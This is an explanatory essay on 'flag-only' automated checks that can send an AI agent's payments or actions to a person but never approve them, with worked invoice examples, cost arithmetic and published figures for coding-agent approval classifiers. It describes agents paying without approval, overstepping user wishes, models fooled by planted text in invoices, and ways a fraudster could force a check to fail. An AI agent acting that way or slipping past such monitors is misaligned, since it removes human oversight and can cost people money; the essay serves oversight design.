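# Automated second checks on AI outputs that can flag but never clear

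## What is a check that can flag an AI output but never clear it?

A flag-only check is a second automated check on an AI system's output, such as a payment, a message, a decision on an application or a change to a database record. It can send the output to a person before it takes effect, but it cannot approve the output or cancel another check's objection. The check is typically a language model that reads the output along with the material it came from and judges whether the output makes sense given that material.

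Flag-only checks are designed for AI agents, which are language models with access to software tools. An agent can look up an invoice, register a payment or send an email without anyone typing the command. Anyone who wants a second model to check the agent's work has to decide how much power to give it. The second model could be allowed to approve, refuse or correct the work, but a flag-only check can only alert a person.

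### An agent that pays invoices

*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a set of test tasks for AI agents in office work, includes a case in which an agent handles a company's supplier payments. A supervisor asks it to register a payment of 86,400 to a firm called Furui Bearings, due the next day, and to approve the payment if it falls within the supervisor's limit. The first policy file the agent would open, dated January 2025, sets the limit at 100,000 per payment and refers to a change notice for later updates. That notice lowered the limit to 50,000, effective four days before the request. The agent should therefore register the payment and leave the approval to the finance manager, but it will approve the payment too if it stops reading after the first file.

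Current models make this kind of mistake in tests. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, agents had to get approval for a specific amount before moving money. In one attempt, the Gemini model read its revised request as still pending and transferred $51,800 anyway, though it had approval for only $43,650. Altogether, 41 attempts failed on approval. In some the agent paid without approval, in others it paid too much, and in five it paid $20.47 too little.

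In the Furui case, the agent is the first model, and its proposed action is to approve a payment of 86,400. The person is the finance manager, and the effect is the bank transfer. Before any money moves, the second model receives the proposal along with the invoice and the policy files. If it detects the change notice, it flags the payment, which then waits for the manager. If it also misses the notice, it raises no flag, and the payment follows the company's procedure as it would have without the second check.

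### The terms

A *flag* is the check's signal that an output must not take effect until a person has looked at it. An output is on *hold* while it waits for a person's decision. *Blocking* an output stops it without a person deciding. *Clearing* an output lets it take effect when it would otherwise have gone to a person or been stopped.

A flag is of little use without a reason. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) sets the task of building a screen that reviews supplier invoices and flags those a person should check. Part of the score depends on whether the stated reason is the right discrepancy, with amounts and line references a reviewer can act on.

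The *baseline route* of an output is what would happen to it (act, hold or block) if the second check did not exist. The company's own procedure determines this. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on tracing agents' failures to their causes, gives a procedure for invoices from professional-services firms: match the order, the receipt and the invoice, then route the payment to the accounts-payable manager for approval. The baseline route of a matching invoice is therefore hold. A more relaxed company with the same second check might pay matching invoices below some limit automatically, which makes their baseline route act.

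*Silence* means that the check ran successfully and raised no flag. A call that timed out, or a reply that the surrounding software could not read, does not count as silence. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with fixed rules, reports two systems connected with a hackathon that recorded failed checks as good results. One recorded an unreachable model as "yes", and the other recorded an unreadable reply as "clean".

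With these terms the check's whole effect on an output fits in a small table.

| Baseline route | Check is silent | Check flags |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Act | Hold |
| Hold | Hold | Hold |
| Block | Block | Block |

Only one cell differs from the baseline. The operator decides separately whether to hold the output or fall back on the baseline route after a failed call, and neither choice releases anything that the baseline would have held.

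### The defining property

Leave aside the outputs that the baseline blocks, since a flag changes nothing for them. Let B be the set of outputs that would wait for a person without the check, and let F be the set that the check flags. With the check in place, the held set is

B ∪ F,

that is, every output in B, in F or in both. Whatever F turns out to be, B ∪ F contains B. So nothing the second model does can take a case away from the finance manager that would have reached the manager without it. This is true of an excellent model and of a useless one, and it is still true of a model that a fraudster has fooled with a line of text in the invoice.

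Suppose the agent proposes ten payments. The company's procedure holds payments 1, 2 and 3 (the set B), and the check flags payments 3 and 8 (the set F). The manager then sees payments 1, 2, 3 and 8. The flag on payment 3 doesn't change its route, although the reason for the flag may help the manager. The check changes the routing only for F \ B, the flagged payments that would otherwise have gone straight through, which here is payment 8. If the check had flagged nothing, the manager would still have seen payments 1, 2 and 3.

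Suppose the second model can also clear outputs, and let C be the set it clears. The held set becomes (B ∪ F) \ C, which may not contain all of B. If the model clears payment 2, the manager sees only payments 1, 3 and 8, and payment 2 goes out without the manager's review.

The property also holds when more checks are added. With flagged sets F₁, F₂ and so on, the held set is B ∪ F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ …, so the order of the checks does not matter and a new check cannot release anything another check has flagged. Handschuh and colleagues call the general form Fail-Safe Union. Their example is a payment desk with three outcomes in order of strictness (release, hold, block), where the strictest verdict from any source applies. The language model in their version "may refuse too, but never admit", so its role is slightly broader than that of a flag-only check, which can hold but not block. They relate the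 idea to an older rule for access permissions in computer systems, under which any applicable refusal overrides the permissions.

### Approvers, filters and rewriters

Several common designs also put a second model after the first and differ in what that model may do.

Some checkers can approve work as well as flag it. In *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), a design for chains of cooperating AI agents, a screening step marks each piece of work "pass" or "escalate". A language model reviews escalated work more fully, while passed work proceeds without that review. If the reviewer would otherwise have examined everything, each "pass" is a clearance, and a mistaken one removes a review the work would have had.

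A filter that blocks outputs has the opposite fault, because nobody is there to rescue a good output that it rejects. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) describes a gateway that rejects some of the agents' drafts automatically, without taking any of the human approvers' time, and sends others to people. The automatic half lets nothing dangerous through that the baseline would have stopped, but it can reject good drafts. In the case of the Furui payment, the company does owe the money, and only the approver was wrong. The finance manager can still pay the invoice after a flag, but an outright block would leave the supplier unpaid.

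A model that rewrites the output is harder to classify. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) describes a system that scores a text for compliance and, if the score is too low, has a model rewrite it up to three times. A person receives the case only if the last rewrite still fails, so a text that failed at first can pass after a rewrite without anyone seeing it. In the invoice example, a rewriting model might lower the amount to 50,000, which would satisfy the limit but underpay the supplier. A flag-only check has to leave the proposal unchanged, because a changed proposal is a new output with its own baseline route.

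### What the guarantee leaves open

This property determines who reviews an output, but it doesn't guarantee that they will judge it correctly. The manager may approve a flagged fraudulent payment or refuse a correct one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which deals with human review of AI-written software, points out that clicking "approve" takes far less effort than reading the change and running the tests, and that a change that is easy to approve can look much like one that somebody has verified.

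*How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) describes a small check of this kind that used language models. Choi, the only annotator, classified 300 English sentences by a property of their logic, roughly whether words such as "no" or "most" change which inferences the sentence supports. As a check, two language models from different families judged the same sentences. Their role was "restricted in advance to screening", so they could select sentences for a second human look, but their answers did not count as evidence that the labels were reliable. A sentence went back to Choi if either model disagreed with the human label or gave no answer. The planned runs selected 48 sentences. Two further runs with other settings, which Choi added afterwards, selected 23 more.

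In the notation above, B was empty, because every first label would have stood without the models, and F held 71 of the 300 sentences. Choi judged all 71 again and changed none of the labels that the models had been screening. Those labels might have been right, or Choi might have made the same mistake twice, since Choi had also assigned the first labels and could see the models' answers the second time. This case also differs from the invoice example in that the models were checking a person's work.

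The same arrangement did change results in literature reviews, where researchers first screen hundreds of papers by title and abstract. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), flags from language models exposed human errors that could have left some evidence out of the review. The paper recommends the practice but acknowledges that its effect still needs a quantitative study.

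The usefulness of a flag depends largely on who or what reviews the flagged case. In *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026), uncertain screening decisions went back to the same language model that had made them. Across eight datasets, an average of 22.2% of papers got this second pass, and no decisions changed. The paper recommends using a human reviewer or a simpler routing rule instead.

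### Three hard cases

Suppose a caterer's invoice for 1,200 matches its order and falls under every limit. The check runs and raises no flag, and the payment goes out. The check has not cleared the payment, because the payment's baseline route was act, so it would have gone out without the check. If the invoice later turns out to be fraudulent, the check has missed a fraud, but it has not let through anything that a person would otherwise have seen.

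Whether a check counts as flag-only depends heavily on the baseline, meaning what would happen to the outputs without the check, and this is not part of the software. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) presents a selector for content moderation, the policing of what people post online. The selector estimates the probability that a language model's decision on a post is correct, accepts the decision if the estimate is above a threshold, and sends the rest to human reviewers. The paper calculates costs against a baseline of always trusting the model. Against that baseline, the selector can only add human review, so it is a flag-only check. On a platform where moderators used to read every post, the same code would clear decisions above the threshold and so would not be flag-only.

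A flag-only check can therefore start clearing outputs without anyone changing the check itself. Suppose the accounts-payable manager signs off every invoice, and the company adds a second model that can only flag. Some months later, perhaps because the queue is long and the flags have come to look dependable, the company tells the manager to look only at flagged invoices. The held set is now F instead of B, and every invoice in B \ F goes out because the check didn't flag it, so the check is clearing those invoices even if it is still labelled flag-only.

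In the code, the operator shrank the baseline B and the check did nothing new, but the check's silence may still be clearing invoices. Whether it is depends on what would happen if the company switched the check off. If the manager would go back to signing every invoice, the check's silence is what keeps those invoices from the manager, so the check is clearing them. If the company had dropped the review for an unrelated reason and would not bring it back, B really is smaller and the check is still flag-only. An outsider will find it hard to tell these situations apart unless the company wrote down its baseline beforehand.

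The US Food and Drug Administration's order *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) does state this explicitly, for software that scans medical images and notifies clinicians of urgent ones. Such a device "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and the standard of care "remains the default option for all cases". Every image is already in B, so B ∪ F equals B, and a notification can affect only how soon somebody reads the image.

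The last difficulty is timing. Many hospitals read X-rays in order of arrival, according to *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, and software that moves some patients up the list moves others down. The FDA names this as a risk of the device type, because a notification about one patient may delay the review of another's images. In *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024) calculate the average wait per image with and without the software.

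A check that moves a case down the queue does not clear it, as long as only a person's decision can end the hold. The case stays in the held set however long it waits. But suppose the payment system also releases any invoice that nobody has opened within two days. A check that sends an invoice to the bottom of a three-day queue then clears it by delay, and B ∪ F no longer describes what the manager sees. Even a strict flag-only check slows things down a little, because each payment in F \ B joins the manager's queue and the payments behind it wait longer. Furui's money is due the next day, so a wait like that could make the payment late.

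## Why withhold the power to clear, and when is that the wrong choice?

A day's delay to Furui's money annoys a supplier, while a transfer to a fraudster may never be recovered. The case for a flag-only check has four premises: a wrong release does much more harm than a needless hold, the check's error rates are uncertain, a check that can only add holds can be added to a working system without anyone re-examining the rest of it, and a person can undo a hold. All four are open to objection, and two companies that make coding agents have built systems in which a model gives the approval.

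### The cost of a wrong release

Suppose a fraudulent invoice costs the company 20,000 if it pays, and a review costs 10 in the manager's time. Let p be the probability that a held invoice is fraudulent, L the loss from paying it and h the cost of the review. Releasing the invoice without a review is cheaper on average only if

p × L < h.

With these numbers, p has to be below h/L, or 1 in 2,000. If 1% of the invoices a model cleared were fraudulent, each clearance would save 10 and lose 200 on average.

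The inequality assumes that the manager catches every fraud, which is generous. If the manager catches only a share d, a review prevents an average loss of p × d × L, and clearing pays off when p is below h/(d × L). For a manager who notices half the frauds, the threshold is 1 in 1,000. For one who notices 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that people caught in an experiment discussed below, it is 1 in 272. The difference between the two costs therefore isn't enough to decide whether to allow clearing. Holds are worth less when the reviewer is careless, and the company then has to improve the review or rely on it less.

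### How well anyone knows the error rates

A standard of 1 in 2,000 is hard to test. If a company examines n cleared invoices and finds no fraud, it can claim with 95% confidence that the true fraud rate is below about 3/n. To show that it meets the standard, it would need to examine about 6,000 cleared invoices and find no fraud in any of them. Even that result may not hold next year, because the fraud may be different.

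Developers measure their models and publish the results, but these vary with the test. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a classifier to approve or block the actions of its coding agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of the dangerous actions collected from real sessions but only 5.7% of synthetic attempts to leak data. The 17% is based on just 52 actions, so its 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a miss rate of 12% on synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, and 7% after Anthropic improved the classifier.

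An operator can add a flag-only check without knowing which of these figures applies to its work, because a poor check causes unnecessary reviews but can't release any outputs. The operator still needs to know which figures apply to decide whether the check is worth running.

### Adding a check to a system that already works

A payment procedure may contain dozens of reasons to hold an invoice. If a new model can clear invoices, someone has to decide which of those reasons it may cancel. With a flag-only check, nobody has to make that decision, because the model's verdict "can only tighten", as Handschuh and colleagues put it.

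This argument covers how invoices are routed, but not how people react to the check. A manager who knows that a model has read every invoice may read them less carefully, and a longer queue leaves less time for each. The review can then get worse even though no fewer invoices are held. The premise therefore holds only for routing. It is still useful because an operator who adds a flag-only check has to examine only the manager's behaviour, while adding a model that can clear invoices means examining the routing as well.

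### Undoing a hold

The manager can release a held payment in a minute, while nobody can recall an email that a customer has read. But a hold ends only when someone acts on it, so if the manager is away until Thursday and Furui's money is due on Wednesday, the hold has the same effect as a refusal.

A company can keep most holds short by naming a deputy and monitoring how long items have been in the queue. It should also treat h as rising over time. A review that costs 10 on the first day may cost 500 in late fees by the third, and at some point the delay costs more than the fraud it might prevent.

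### Two coding agents with a model as approver

OpenAI's Codex is an agent that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. A sandbox, a set of limits that the computer enforces, lets Codex read files, edit within a chosen folder and run local commands. Anything else needs approval. Until April 2026, users had to either give that approval themselves or choose a mode called Full Access, which removes the limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes a further option, Auto-review, in which a separate agent gives or refuses the approval.

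Their illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI contains 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 needed approval and so made up B. The reviewing agent approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so a person saw three of the 720 actions. In a flag-only role, the same model would have flagged seven actions and left all 720 for the user to decide.

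Auto-review can let through actions it should have denied. On synthetic tests it denied 99.3% of the cases in which planted text had redirected the agent, but only 90.3% of those in which the agent had overstepped the user's wishes. About one overstep in ten would have gone ahead without a person reviewing it. OpenAI used synthetic cases because its own traffic contains too few dangerous actions to test on. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee of security, and they don't offer it as protection against a model that hides its intentions. OpenAI calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", and the sandbox limits stay in force.

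Anthropic's counterpart is the auto mode of its coding agent, Claude Code. Fixed rules let through actions such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. A classifier checks the rest in two stages. First, a quick model call returns a yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, a slower call uses reasoning to review the same material and can overturn the flag. A blocked action goes back to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually tries something else. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user takes over.

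Both stages run on the same model, but the slower one can clear what the quick one has flagged. Anthropic published error rates with and without the slower stage. The quick stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the real dangerous ones. Both stages together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of the dangerous ones. Letting the slower stage clear flags therefore removes about 810 flags per 10,000 harmless actions, but lets through about ten more of every 100 dangerous ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the slower stage removes nearly 8,000 false alarms for each additional miss.

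Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, and it supported the decision with an experiment. An outside vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Auto mode judged the same commands. The published totals give these counts:

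| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% and auto mode caught 89%. If every command had needed approval from both, the testers would have added six catches to auto mode's 937. A flag-only check would work differently, because the tester could still approve a flagged command. Auto mode caught 800 commands that the testers missed, and the experiment did not test how many of these the testers would have refused after seeing a flag and a reason.

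The testers worked in a staged environment on projects that were not their own, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell with repetition, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. A finance manager who reviews ten invoices a day may do much better. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

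### The information in silence

Suppose the accounts-payable manager signs 1,000 invoices a month, of which ten are fraudulent. A second model flags eight of the ten, along with 50 good invoices. Two of the 942 unflagged invoices are fraudulent. The chance of fraud is therefore 1 in 100 for an invoice before the check and 1 in 471 for one the check doesn't flag. (A later section gives the general formula.) A flag-only design still sends the manager all 942. A critic would object that this wastes the information the check provides about them.

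The critic is right when the reviews cost more than they save. In the example from the start of this section, reviewing the 942 invoices that the check didn't flag costs 9,420. That is worthwhile if the manager catches both frauds, which saves 40,000. But a manager who catches only 13.6% of frauds saves 5,440 on average, so the company would do better to clear those invoices without review.

Confidence-gated cascades put the critic's view into practice. A cheap model answers a question and estimates the probability that its answer is right. If the probability reaches a threshold, the program acts on the answer; otherwise it passes the question to a more expensive model or a person. The idea dates to Chow's 1970 rule for trading errors against refusals to answer. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, tested such cascades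 on 600 requests to a virtual assistant, each with one of 150 possible meanings.

The cheap model alone was right on 86.3% of the requests and the expensive one on 91.3%. The cascade passed on a quarter of them and was right on 92.7%, at 43% of the expensive model's cost. The gain in accuracy was small enough to be chance, so what the cascade bought was the saving. Its accuracy follows a simple identity,

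A = A₁ + e × Δ,

where A₁ is the cheap model's accuracy, e the share passed on and Δ the expensive model's advantage on that share. Here Δ comes to about 26 percentage points. On the three quarters that the cheap model kept, nobody looked again.

How much a gate may handle by itself depends heavily on how sure its owner wants to be. The expensive model could answer 93% of the assistant's requests by itself with a threshold chosen on separate data to aim for 5% errors. Rafe and Das then used a stricter method, which ensures with 90% confidence that the error rate stays at or below 5%, and the share fell to 52.8%. On a synthetic set of office decisions that includes invoice processing, the share was 8.3%, although "error" there means disagreement with another model's answers. A 5% error rate is also a hundred times the 1 in 2,000 needed for the fraudulent invoices.

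The guarantee also holds only for new cases that resemble the ones used to set the threshold. A gate tuned on ordinary requests still accepted 31% of requests that matched none of the 150 meanings. Adding "none of these" to the list of answers reduced that to 19.5%. The problem is worse for invoices, because the 1 in 471 is an average over past invoices and a fraudster writes the next one to look ordinary.

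As a middle course, the manager can read flagged invoices first and most closely and give unflagged ones a shorter look, but still review every invoice. This makes use of the lack of a flag, but saves only part of the time that skipping unflagged invoices would. The critic's case for skipping them is good where the company has checked a large sample of unflagged invoices and a single error costs little, but it is weak for large payments.

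### What people do when the checks are tedious

A flag-only check never reduces the number of cases a person has to review. If that number is already too high, people find ways to review fewer, and the check's guarantee no longer protects the cases they skip, because it only prevents the check itself from removing cases from review.

This has already happened with coding agents. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had written rules that let Codex run any command beginning with "python". Others switched to Full Access. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that users approve 97% of the prompts they do see. They reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they evidently can say no when the question seems worth reading. The pressure grows as agents do more work. In *Running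 auto mode in production*, written for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) says that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

On this view, auto mode should be compared with an agent that has no check at all. By that comparison, a classifier that misses 17% of dangerous actions is a large improvement, while a stricter check doesn't help if people have switched it off.

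Both companies sell these agents and benefit when users get through more work, so their figures should be treated with some caution. More importantly, a developer who finds the prompts tedious can usually turn them off, but the supervisor who asked for the Furui payment cannot turn off the finance manager's review. Someone senior can, for example by telling the manager to look only at flagged invoices, but an auditor can find that decision.

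An operator can also reduce the human work without giving a model the power to clear. In OpenAI's snapshot, the sandbox dealt with 9,280 actions and left only 720 for the reviewing agent. A company could adopt a written rule to pay matching invoices under 500 without a signature, and have a flag-only check watch them. That rule, chosen by a person, would make B smaller and increase the number of payments whose route a flag can change. Fixed limits have drawbacks too. For example, Anthropic points out that a sandbox needs new configuration for each new capability.

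So the objection is close to decisive when the person who bears the tedium also controls the switch. Otherwise, it is mainly a reason to keep B small enough for people to review properly.

### When a hold is the wrong default

Some errors do no more harm than a delay. If an assistant sends a billing question to technical support, a colleague transfers it, and the customer loses ten minutes. Holding the question until a person has checked the route might lose the same ten minutes. If so, L equals h, the threshold h/L is 1, and holding the question never does less harm than letting it through. The company should let the most accurate model it can afford choose the route, with full power to overrule the other model.

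In other cases, holding an output for review causes the harm. Suppose an assistant in an elderly man's home proposes to call an ambulance. A needless call wastes a crew's time, but a late one may kill him. A check that can only flag the call is no use here, because it either changes nothing or delays the ambulance. A second model would be useful if it could call an ambulance when the first had decided not to.

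A hold also needs someone to end it. Claude Code can run as part of an automatic process, with nobody to ask. In that setting, Anthropic ends the process after repeated blocks. A flag-only check would have to do much the same, so its flags would effectively be blocks.

### Software that may approve but not refuse

In health insurance, wrongly refusing a treatment can do more harm than wrongly approving it. Before paying for a treatment, an insurer may ask whether it is medically necessary, which is called utilization review. A wrong approval means the insurer pays for care the patient didn't need, while a wrong refusal may leave the patient without care. California's legislature was mainly worried about refusals. Insurers there denied about a quarter of claims in 2024, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025).

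California law already allowed only a physician or another qualified health professional to deny or modify a request for care on grounds of medical necessity, but it did not restrict approvals in the same way. California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), which took effect in January 2025, extends the restriction to software. Under it, an AI tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on those grounds. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024), an analysis of an earlier draft, cites a lawsuit alleging that UnitedHealth used an algorithm to cut off payment for rehabilitation too soon. It also notes that slow decisions can increase the risk to patients, and that insurers may not demand prior authorization in an emergency.

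The California text does not clearly let software approve on its own. Approval is not on the list of things a tool must not do, but the next sentence reserves every determination of medical necessity to a clinician, and a strict reader could take that to include favourable ones. People sometimes summarise such a rule as "software may approve, but only a person may refuse", which goes slightly further than the text. Insurers' associations had opposed the earlier draft because they understood it to require a clinician's final approval for any decision involving AI.

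Under an approve-only rule, software can remove cases from B but can never refuse one. This saves clinicians' time, which a flag-only check cannot do, but it exposes the insurer to wrong approvals. Clinicians who review only the requests the software didn't approve may also come to see each one as a likely refusal.

A flag-only check can cause delay that the law, read literally, forbids. Suppose an insurer approves routine requests automatically and adds a second model that sends doubtful ones to a clinician. Each flag then turns an immediate approval into a wait. If every request already went to a clinician, a flag would cause no delay. The clinician would have up to five business days to decide, or 72 hours if the patient's health is in serious and imminent danger.

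## How is a flag-only check built?

When a hold is the right default, the check takes very little code. Most of the work is in handling cases where the second model fails to answer, answers vaguely or is asked again, because a badly built check can clear outputs in any of them.

### The combination rule

The operator first ranks the possible outcomes from least to most strict: release (called *act* in the earlier table), hold, block. The company's fixed rules and the second model then each produce a verdict on the payment. The program takes the stricter verdict and records which of the two produced it.

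```
strictness: release = 0, hold = 1, block = 2

for each payment:
    rules        = verdict of the fixed rules, or hold if they give none
    reply        = answer of the second model
    second_model = release  if reply is "no objection"
                   hold     in every other case
    outcome      = the stricter of rules and second_model
    set_by       = every source whose verdict equals outcome
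    if outcome is hold: wait for a person
```

Because "no objection" counts as release, the lowest value in the order, the second model can't lower the verdict of the rules.

Handschuh and colleagues give a working program for the general pattern, Fail-Safe Union, and two payments to test it on. One is 1,200 for catering at an alumni evening. The other is 8,400, with the purpose line "Urgent: transfer today, the CEO approved it by phone, do not call back". The rules hold any payment above 5,000. The first two rows below trace these payments through the pseudocode, and the other rows are variations on them.

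| Payment | Rules | Second model | Outcome | Set by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catering, 1,200 | Release | Release | Release | Both |
| "CEO approved", 8,400 | Hold | Hold | Hold | Both |
| "CEO approved", 4,800 | Release | Hold | Hold | Second model |
| "CEO approved", 8,400, second model fooled | Hold | Release | Hold | Rules |
| Catering, 1,200, call fails | Release | Hold | Hold | Second model (no answer) |

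The third row shows why the check is needed, since no rule about amounts would have stopped that payment. In the fourth row, the second model wrongly raises no flag because of the purpose line, but the payment still waits for the manager.

The last column helps find the cause when something goes wrong. Handschuh and colleagues built a system of rules and models to sort simulated callers to a medical telephone line. At first it was right in 243 of 280 runs, while a model working alone was right in 274. They used the recorded verdicts and reasons to trace the errors to a single cause, which they corrected in one place. The system was then right in 278 of 280 runs, and in 199 of 200 with new callers.

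The same one-way rule works with the roles reversed. Temporal, which makes workflow software, publishes a recipe for moderating posts called *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*. A language model gives the first verdict, and fixed rules can only make it stricter. In one example, the model passes a friendly message that contains an email address, and a rule blocks it. The program stores the model's reasoning beneath the rule's, so a reviewer can read both.

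### The precedent in access control

Software that decides whether someone may open a file often has to consult several policies that may disagree. XACML, a language for writing such policies from the standards body OASIS, has a deny-overrides rule, which is the precedent for Fail-Safe Union mentioned earlier. Under this rule, one Deny from any policy decides the result. When there are only two possible outcomes, this is the same as taking the strictest verdict.

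The standard's program stops at the first Deny, because nothing after it can change the result. A flag-only check should keep going, because its result goes to a person who needs all the reasons. If the rules hold the 8,400 payment for its size and the program never runs the second model, the manager sees only that the payment is large and may overlook the purpose line.

OASIS offers several ways to treat a policy that the software cannot evaluate. The older version of deny-overrides for combining policies treats an error as a Deny. A variant called permit-unless-deny treats everything except a Deny as a Permit, including errors. The current deny-overrides returns "Indeterminate" if the failed policy might have given a Deny and no other policy did, with a label for the answers that were possible.

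### When the second model does not answer

A designer of a flag-only check faces much the same choice, and Handschuh and colleagues name two options. In a *strict union*, a failed call counts as a hold, as in the last row of the table. In a *rule floor*, if the call fails, only the rules' verdict counts.

The difference is largest during an outage. If a company makes 400 payments a day, the rules hold 40 of them, and the model service is down for half the day, a strict union gives the manager about 180 additional payments to review. At the earlier cost of 10 per review, those reviews cost 1,800. Under a rule floor, the 180 payments go out checked only by the rules. If the manager catches every fraud, the strict union is again cheaper when more than 1 in 2,000 of these payments are fraudulent. Handschuh and colleagues recommend the floor when holding everything would cost more than what the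 rules alone miss, and they want the outcome to record the model's absence.

This comparison assumes that failures affect payments at random. A fraudster who knows about the floor could cause a failure on purpose, perhaps with an attachment too long for the model to read. A company could guard against this by using the floor only when the whole service is down, and holding any payment whose call fails while others succeed.

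Before applying either option, the program can retry a failed call. This doesn't cancel anything, because a failed call has produced no verdict. Repeating a call that returned a flag, however, would give the output a second chance to get through. Temporal's recipe makes up to three attempts after temporary errors, such as too many requests at once. It doesn't repeat a request that can never succeed, such as one for a retired model. The system in *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* retries up to five times when the service is busy, which takes about half a minute unless the service specifies a different wait.

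The record should distinguish a hold after a failed call from a hold after a flag. A contributor to an OASIS mailing list pointed out that if errors are turned into Deny, nobody can tell a real Deny from a potential one. Without that distinction, a manager with 180 additional payments would waste time looking for objections that don't exist.

It is easy to overlook a readable reply that gives a reason but no verdict. The program by Handschuh and colleagues has one rule for a failed call and another for a verdict outside the permitted words, but such a reply appears to match neither. The fixed rules would then decide alone, although a strict union should hold the payment. The program has been run only on recorded replies, so this case may not have come up. The pseudocode above avoids the gap because it treats everything except "no objection" as a hold.

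### What the second model sees

The second model can find an error only in the material it receives. In the payment program, it reads only the purpose line, so it can notice the pressure not to call back but not that the amount differs from the invoice.

To catch the mistake in the Furui payment, the second model would need the supervisor's request, the proposed payment, the invoice and the policy files, including the change notice. Ordinary code should collect these from the company's systems. If the agent supplies them instead, it may pass on the January policy file without the change notice, which it never opened, and the second model will check the payment against the wrong limit.

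The proposal sent to the check should be the actual payment command, with its amount and account number, because the agent's description of it may be wrong. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends, for cybersecurity work, giving a reviewer the exact proposed action and only the context needed to evaluate it.

The context given to a check can be too general, as it is in the legal-compliance agent. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* describes an index of 847 passages from thirteen legal instruments, but the model that scores a text receives only a summary of three of those instruments. The summary is the same for every text, so a statement about medicine exports gets the same legal background as one about personal data. The paper acknowledges this limit, and it did not test whether the summary improves the scores.

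It is harder to decide whether to include the first model's reasoning. The reasoning may reveal the mistake. If the agent wrote that the limit is 100,000 under the policy of January 2025, the second model can identify which file the agent relied on. But a fluent justification may lead the second model to accept a payment that it would otherwise have flagged. In a flag-only design, the program can make one call with the reasoning and one without, and hold the payment if either raises a flag. This requires an extra call, and the manager gets the false alarms from both.

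### The question and the permitted answers

A question such as "Is this payment correct?" doesn't specify what the second model should look for. A better question for the Furui payment would be "Does any document contradict the agent's authority to approve this amount?" Handschuh and colleagues recommend asking for one thing per call, so checking the account number as well would take a separate call, whose flags would be added to the union. Their prompt for the payment desk also tells the model to choose "hold" when it is unsure.

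The answer should come from a short, fixed list, such as "no objection", "flag" and "unclear". Both "flag" and "unclear" lead to a hold, but the manager can read them differently. Handschuh and colleagues advise against labels that a reader could mistake for content, and prefer "answered" to "yes". In a payment check, "yes" could mean that the payment is fine or that there is a contradiction.

Free text is risky because a program has to search it for the verdict. A program that looks for the word "release" will also find it in "do not release". Handschuh and colleagues warn of the same problem in their test for decision words, where "not admitted" contains "admitted". Temporal's recipe avoids the search by making the model fill in a form, with a verdict of safe, review or block. The program should still check the completed form.

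### A quoted passage with each flag

Each flag should include a passage copied from the documents. For the Furui payment, that would be the sentence in the change notice that lowers the limit to 50,000. The manager can then verify the objection in seconds, and ordinary code can check whether the passage is in the file.

The quotation test shows that the quoted passage exists, but not that it supports the objection. In a pilot study by Handschuh and colleagues, a model reviewed 20 changes to sets of rules, three times each. Half of the changes contained a decision that contradicted the stated reason for the change. The model found the contradiction in 29 of 30 reviews of these changes, and it made no remark in 29 of 30 reviews of the sound changes. All 34 of its remarks quoted the text correctly, so the test removed none, even in the one review that remarked on a sound change. The changes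 were short and the contradictions plain, so the detection rate is weak evidence of how the model would perform on harder material.

The test can do harm with a weaker model. Handschuh and colleagues had a small open model extract facts from documents and rejected any fact without an exact quotation. The rules lowered the model's accuracy from 60% to 45% because the test rejected correct values. In a payment check, an equally strict test would reject genuine objections. If the program can't find the passage quoted in a flag, it should keep the flag and tell the manager that the passage wasn't found.

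The second model can't quote evidence for some errors. If a purchase order is missing, for example, no sentence in the file contradicts the payment, so the model should name the missing document instead.

### Where the check sits and how an output waits

Some software toolkits let a check run alongside the agent to save time. That may be acceptable for a chat reply, but a check on a payment has to finish before the money is sent, because a later flag comes too late to be useful.

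The check also has to run at the right point in the process. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a toolkit in which input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks run only for the agent that gives the final answer. If an agent in the middle makes a payment, neither check covers it. OpenAI recommends putting the check next to the tool that causes the effect, which here is the command that sends the money.

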